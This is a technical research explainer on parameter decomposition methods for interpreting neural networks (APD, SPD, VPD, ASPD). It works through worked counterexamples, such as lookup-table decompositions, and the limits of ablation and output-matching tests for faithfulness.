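If subcomponents correspond to mechanisms, changing one should change a particular behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons. They replaced its write direction to make the model predict "o" next, which would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. They measured the probability of "o" where the subcomponent was active, and the KL divergence from the original model elsewhere.

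The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds a small trained low-rank matrix to the existing weights, often did better. With ten training examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change than the edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but more across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they picked a favourable example, since the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt only with emoticons. The experiment still usefully combines the two kinds of measurement, because it uses a label for the intended change and output matching for everything else.

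### SPD on GPT-2 small

Before VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". GPT-2 small correctly predicts the last word of both. The decomposition is trained only to match GPT-2 small's outputs, so the correct sports affect only the choice of sentences and the later checks.

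A decomposition of a large model trained on only two sentences can easily match the model's outputs without using the model's original mechanism. Most of the weights are irrelevant to those sentences, so training can use them to build a new mechanism that produces the right outputs. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could produce the answers directly, and the importance penalty would then remove the original mechanism from the explanation. On a larger dataset, such shortcuts would cause large errors on other inputs.

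To discourage this, Christensen and Riggs Smith added losses that replace only a random subset of layers and leave the others as they were:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{partial}}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x;W^1,\dots,W'^{\,l\in M},\dots,W^L),\,f(x;W)\big),$$

where $M$ is the chosen subset. One version uses the importances as masks and the other uses random masks. A shortcut in the last layer then has to work alongside the original weights of the other layers, and it disappears whenever the last layer isn't in the subset. These partial losses had coefficients of 10, compared with 0.1 for the versions that replace every layer or one layer at a time.

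The result had 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. In the first feed-forward layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". To check that these described GPT-2 itself, Christensen and Riggs Smith went back to the original weights and removed the corresponding directions:

$$W\leftarrow W-\sum_k(\hat u_k^\top W\hat v_k)\,\hat u_k\hat v_k^\top .$$

Here $\hat u_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the subcomponent's two vectors, scaled to length 1. The formula removes only the part of the original matrix that connects those two directions. If SPD had produced a mechanism that the original matrix didn't contain, removing it this way should have had little effect.

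The probability of the correct sport fell sharply after the edits. For Kobe Bryant, the largest drop required removing one direction for the first name and another for the surname. The edits mostly affected only the intended fact, and this was also true in a check on 100 other factual sentences. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the association from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete.

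This is better evidence than a low reconstruction loss on the two training sentences, because the intervention is on the original network. But the main measurement is the probability of the correct word, which doesn't show how much the rest of the distribution changed. The objection from Bushnaq and colleagues about untested adversarial ablations applies here too. The count of 96 subcomponents also leaves out some computation in attention. A head whose query and key matrices have no active subcomponents still attends equally to every available position. For this reason, Christensen and Riggs Smith don't compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning methods.

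The expected answer was clearer for a two-layer toy transformer trained on induction. SPD found the expected two-step circuit, with one subcomponent in each query and key matrix and in the first value matrix. The second value matrix used 11 subcomponents, probably because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The final outputs matched almost exactly, with a KL divergence of about 0.0001, but the attention patterns in the first layer differed from the target model's by 0.385 on average. SPD compared outputs only at the last token, where most first-layer attention has no effect, so it could omit that attention without penalty.

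## Can a decomposition pass either test and still misdescribe the network?

A decomposition can pass either test and still misdescribe the network if the test tries only one ablation per input. The APD and VPD papers each describe a made-up decomposition that sums exactly to the target model's weights and reproduces its output on every input, but has nothing to do with how the model works. Both decompositions also pass the task-loss test, since equal outputs have equal loss.

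### Expert networks plus a remainder

In the example from Braun and colleagues, the components are separately trained expert networks, plus a remainder that restores the weight sum. A network with two neurons is enough to show the problem. Each neuron multiplies the input $x$ by a read weight and applies ReLU, and the output adds up the results after multiplying each by a write weight. The target model outputs $6|x|$, using neuron 1 for positive inputs and neuron 2 for negative ones. The experts use the opposite neurons:

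| | Read, neuron 1 | Read, neuron 2 | Write, neuron 1 | Write, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 2 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| Expert for positive inputs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Expert for negative inputs | −1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Remainder | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The last three rows add up to the first, so the decomposition passes the weight-sum test. For $x=1$, the target model outputs $3\times2=6$ and the first expert alone outputs $6\times1=6$. The second expert does the same for $x=-1$. The decomposition therefore passes output matching with no error, using one component per input. If the correct answer is 5, the squared loss is 1 with or without ablating the other components, so the decomposition also passes both versions of the task-loss test. Yet it assigns positive inputs to neuron 2, which is inactive on those inputs in the target model.

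The remainder can be as complicated as it needs to be, because APD's simplicity penalty applies only to active components. APD's attribution step gives some protection, since it computes gradients at the target model's weights. For $x=1$, the attributions are 0 for the expert that should be active, 9 for the other expert and 3 for the remainder. APD would keep the wrong expert, which outputs 0, and the mismatch with the target model's output would reveal the error. But gradient attributions are unreliable in larger networks, for instance when an attention head's softmax is saturated.

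A task-loss test would accept even experts whose outputs differ from the target model's. If the correct answer is 5, an expert that outputs 4 has the same loss as a target model that outputs 6. Someone could train the experts on labels alone, without running the target model, and use its weights only to calculate the remainder.

### One made-up component per data point

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a decomposition that is a lookup table of the training data. Each data point has its own low-rank component, which gives the right output on that point and has causal importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One further component, with importance 0 on every input, makes the components sum to the network's weights.

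The toy matrix with rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ shows how this works. The input $(1,0)$ needs both the sum piece and the difference piece from the earlier split, which together output $(1,2)$. A lookup table could instead add a component for this input alone, and cancel it with its exact negative:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.5&0.5\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

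The third matrix alone outputs $(1,2)$ for the input $(1,0)$, so it passes output matching and the task-loss test. The four matrices together pass the weight-sum test.

The lookup table has lower sparsity penalties than the original split because it needs one component for $(1,0)$ instead of two. VPD's frequency penalty is also lower for the table, because each component is used only once. Ignoring the averaging over positions, the penalty is $1000\log_2 1001\approx9{,}967$ for one mechanism used 1,000 times, and a total of 1,000 for 1,000 components used once each. But the table doesn't work on new data. It has no entry for the input $(0,1)$, for which the sum and difference pieces correctly give $(2,1)$.

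### A similar failure in a trained language model

Vigouroux and Sharkey found a milder form of the problem when they decomposed a 12-layer transformer using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The subcomponents reproduced the model's outputs on both prompts, but removing any of them from the model badly disturbed its predictions on other text. The activations from two prompts cover only a small part of activation space, and training does not constrain the subcomponents in the rest of it. No test on those two prompts could detect the effect on other text, whether it compared outputs or losses.

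The targeted method also trains on ordinary text, where the subcomponents must work with the rest of the original weights. After this training, deleting the subcomponents specific to one prompt removed its completion and changed predictions elsewhere by less than 0.01 nats. Swapping the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other tokens barely changed. The training loss doesn't measure the effects of such swaps, so this result is better evidence of a real mechanism than a close match on the training prompts.

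### Ablating in every combination

Both made-up decompositions fail when the test includes other combinations of components. For $x=1$ in the two-neuron network, deleting the other expert while keeping the right one and the remainder gives −9 instead of 6. For the input $(1,1)$ in the matrix example, keeping the third matrix but deleting its negative gives $(4,5)$ instead of $(3,3)$.

Deleting whole components in every combination is still not enough to rule out a misleading decomposition. Suppose a neuron has read weight 2 and write weight 3, so it outputs 6 for $x=1$. Splitting its weights $(2,3)$ gives an "expert" $(1,6)$ and a remainder $(1,-3)$. The output is 6 with the remainder fully on or fully off, but $1.5\times4.5=6.75$ with the remainder at half strength. This is why APD's stricter definition of an inactive component, and the definitions in SPD and VPD, include partial ablation.

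Bushnaq and colleagues want this property mainly so that explanations of single inputs can combine into an explanation of the whole network. Suppose the components in a set $S_1$ explain the output on input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ explain it on $x_2$. If unimportant components can't interfere, the network made from both sets still gives the right output on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_1;\theta^*),\qquad f\Big(x_2;\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}P_i\Big)\approx f(x_2;\theta^*).$$

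The lookup table doesn't have this property. Combining its entries for $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ gives the wrong output $(4,5)$ on the first input.

Nobody can test every combination, so SPD samples masks at random and VPD also searches for the worst ones.

### How strict should the adversary be?

A test that let an adversary choose masks without restriction would reject some good decompositions. Suppose 50 unused circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.01, so that the total is zero. Random masks typically change the output by about 0.03, but an adversary can change it by 0.5 by deleting all 50 negative contributions. With 10,000 circuits split the same way, random masks typically change the output by about 0.3, and an adversary can change it by 50. To withstand this attack, a decomposition would have to count every circuit as important on every input.

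This is why VPD's evaluation makes the adversary use the same choices for every text in a batch. If the signs of the noise vary between texts, a mask that shifts one output by 0.5 typically shifts another by only about 0.05. The adversary can still exploit a real defect, such as a leftover component that ruins every output, just as easily as it could with separate choices for each text.

Bushnaq and colleagues defend this restriction with the example of someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology. That person deletes the same set of components for all texts, and this set is very unlikely to match the noise on any particular text. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that the "unused" circuits are slightly involved in the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful, but they think the much shorter description is usually worth that loss of faithfulness.

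They have no fully satisfying rule for how much robustness to require, but they suggest considering which ablations people will actually perform, and on what data. Whether a decomposition is good enough then depends on its intended use, and it could be good enough for one edit but not another.

The test may also be too strict when parts of a mechanism cancel out. Suppose a mechanism consists of two rank-one pieces that add 1 and −1 to the output on some input. Deleting the whole mechanism would not change the output on that input, but VPD ablates the pieces separately and would count both as important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether this matters in practice. Grouping the pieces during training, instead of afterwards, would avoid the problem.

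### Matching hidden activations

APD's other safeguard is to compare some hidden activations with the target model's, so that components can't reach the right output by a different computation. In deeper networks, this also lets the components learn to match the target model one layer at a time. In the two-neuron example, the comparison shows that the experts compute the output differently. For $x=1$, the target model's neurons have the values $(2,0)$ and the expert's have $(0,1)$.

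However, it doesn't exclude every lookup table. The made-up matrix for $(1,0)$ gives the same output as the original matrix on that input. Someone could make up such a component for every matrix in a network, and then all the hidden activations would match too. Only ablating other components would reveal the problem.

Matching hidden activations everywhere would also preserve the noise that Braun and colleagues want to ignore. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −0.3 and an unused component adds 0.2 to its input. The value before the ReLU is −0.1 with the component and −0.3 without it, but the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. A method that compared values before the ReLU would have to keep the component, while in this example a method that compared them after the ReLU would not. Theories of computation in superposition predict a lot of noise of this kind.

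*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) relies much more on local matching. Its method, ASPD, trains components to reproduce the output of the weight matrix they come from. Each component is switched on or off by a feature that must also help reconstruct the network's activations. ASPD leaves out VPD's weight-sum and ablation losses because they had mixed or negative effects in the paper's tests.

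Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. In an odd-one-out test like the one described earlier, where guessing would score 0.20, ASPD scored 0.57 on Qwen-3-8B and VPD scored 0.22. Adding local matching to VPD raised its score from 0.37 to 0.43 on GPT-2 small, but only from 0.22 to 0.24 on Qwen, which is within the margin of error. Other measures didn't reliably improve. Cao and colleagues write that local matching also reduced the overlap between components in all three models, but in their results the overlap rose from 0.18 to 0.24 on Qwen.

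These scores measure whether components have a recognisable meaning, not whether they are mechanistically faithful. ASPD never trains on combinations of ablations and doesn't require the components to sum to the weights, so its objective doesn't exclude a lookup table. The editing results give ASPD some independent support. When Cao and colleagues removed selected ASPD components from Qwen's weights, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on the intended feature as when they removed random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

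### Errors that survive adversarial ablation

A decomposition can also withstand the adversary and still be incomplete. The importance penalty removes support that an almost certain prediction doesn't need, as it did with the seven subcomponents that all supported one token. Suppose either of two mechanisms is enough to raise the right token's probability to 0.9997. Training will drop one of them, and no permitted ablation will reveal this, because the output and the task loss hardly change whether the dropped mechanism is on, off or in between. Someone who used the decomposition to erase a fact would then leave the second copy in the network.

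Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer with two attention layers to copy a number. To create this kind of redundancy, they randomly switched off one layer or the other during training, so that each learned to do the whole task. They then looked for hidden backups by deleting one subcomponent at a time, first from the full model and then from a network containing only the active subcomponents. If a deletion does much more damage in the second case, the full model probably contains a backup that the decomposition missed.

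The test flagged many attention subcomponents in the redundant network, as it should. It found no sign of missing mechanisms for the numpy and pandas prompts, but it did find some preliminary signs in a decomposition of the mechanisms for CSS. The test works only on the few subcomponents whose removal barely affects the full model.

Small distortions can also pass these tests. An attention head compares a query with a key, and the result doesn't change if both are rotated in the same way. Adversarial ablation should prevent such rotations, because it mixes altered keys with original queries. Yet Vigouroux and Sharkey consistently found that the write directions in the query and key matrices varied more between random seeds than other directions did. One reason may be that small rotations have little effect. If a query and a key point the same way, rotating only one of them by 10 degrees reduces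 their dot product by 1.5%.

### Would the same remedies work with a task-loss test?

The closest existing case is VPD's pruning for a single prediction, which could leave a network far more confident than the target model, as in the "princess" example. Anything said here about a full decomposition is analysis, since APD, SPD and VPD don't train one this way.

The ablation tests would still exclude the two-neuron experts if they used the task loss instead of output matching. If the correct answer is 5, the output of −9 has a squared loss of 196, compared with 1 for the target model. But passing would be weaker evidence of faithfulness. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1+0.1\,x_2$ and the earlier two-weight network outputs $x_1+0.2\,x_2$. Deleting any fraction of the second weight changes the output but never raises the loss, so even a perfect adversary searching for a higher loss would not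 find one.

The version that forbids any change in loss would catch this weight, because halving it lowers the loss. But when a network has several outputs, they can still change together in ways that leave the loss the same. For a language model, requiring an unchanged loss for every possible next token would close this gap, but it would also fix every probability, so the test would become output matching.

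The versions of the task-loss test that differ from output matching would guarantee only that no permitted ablation worsens performance, or that none changes the score. That could be enough for compressing a network. It wouldn't let explanations combine in the way Bushnaq and colleagues want, because two sets of components could keep their scores when merged but produce different outputs.

Using the task loss wouldn't make the adversarial test more tolerant of noise either. If the original output is correct, deleting the 50 negative contributions still changes it by 0.5 and raises the squared loss by 0.25. A test that compares hidden activations can't use the task loss instead, because the labels don't give correct values for hidden neurons.

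### Do mechanisms add up in weight space?

The weight-sum requirement could itself cause a wrong description. It rests on an assumption Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity, that a network's mechanisms add up to its weights and the unused ones can be ablated separately. Their half-ablation test supported this assumption in the compressed-computation network, but they consider whether it holds in real networks an empirical question.

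Giving each feature its own component seems to fail when a network stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane and a matrix multiplies everything in that plane by 5. If each feature $v_i$ gets the component $5v_iv_i^\top$, the sum of the components multiplies everything in the plane by 7.5. Shrinking the components by a third corrects the sum, but then each one alone multiplies its feature by only 3.3.

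The defence is that returning the whole matrix as one block is correct, because the matrix has only one mechanism. It does the same thing to every direction, and removing its effect on one feature would disturb the other two. Describing it as three components, or as a million if the plane held a million features, would take more information than its four entries contain.

That defence leads to a further objection, that SPD might never find anything interesting. If the inputs to a matrix are linearly independent, separating them is simple algebra. If they aren't, the requirement that the components sum to the original weights seems to force everything into one block. SPD's results on compressed computation look like this, with 100 separate inputs on one side and a single block on the other.

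But the objection overlooks nonlinearities. Take the same three directions and let a matrix read each one into its own ReLU neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}v_1^\top\\v_2^\top\\v_3^\top\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}v_1^\top\\0\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\v_2^\top\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\0\\v_3^\top\end{pmatrix}$$

When only feature 1 is present, the neurons receive 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns the negative values into 0. Deleting any part of the second and third pieces then leaves the output unchanged. The matrix has rank two, yet it splits into three components that add up exactly and withstand every ablation. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of width 21, with only one circuit active at a time.

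Matrices that write a layer's results back are different, since no ReLU immediately follows them to remove interference. Writing out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise, so networks may well use one shared transformation there. In that case, a correct decomposition should contain a single block for the output matrix, as SPD's does.

These examples show that weight linearity is possible in superposition, but not that trained language models have it. A neuron's response to one input can depend on its other inputs, because they shift the point at which it switches on. A weaker requirement would be that, for every set of mechanisms to be removed, some weights exist that implement the rest, even if subtraction doesn't produce them. This would allow mechanisms that don't combine by adding weights, but it would give up the simple procedure that APD, SPD and VPD use to remove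 them.
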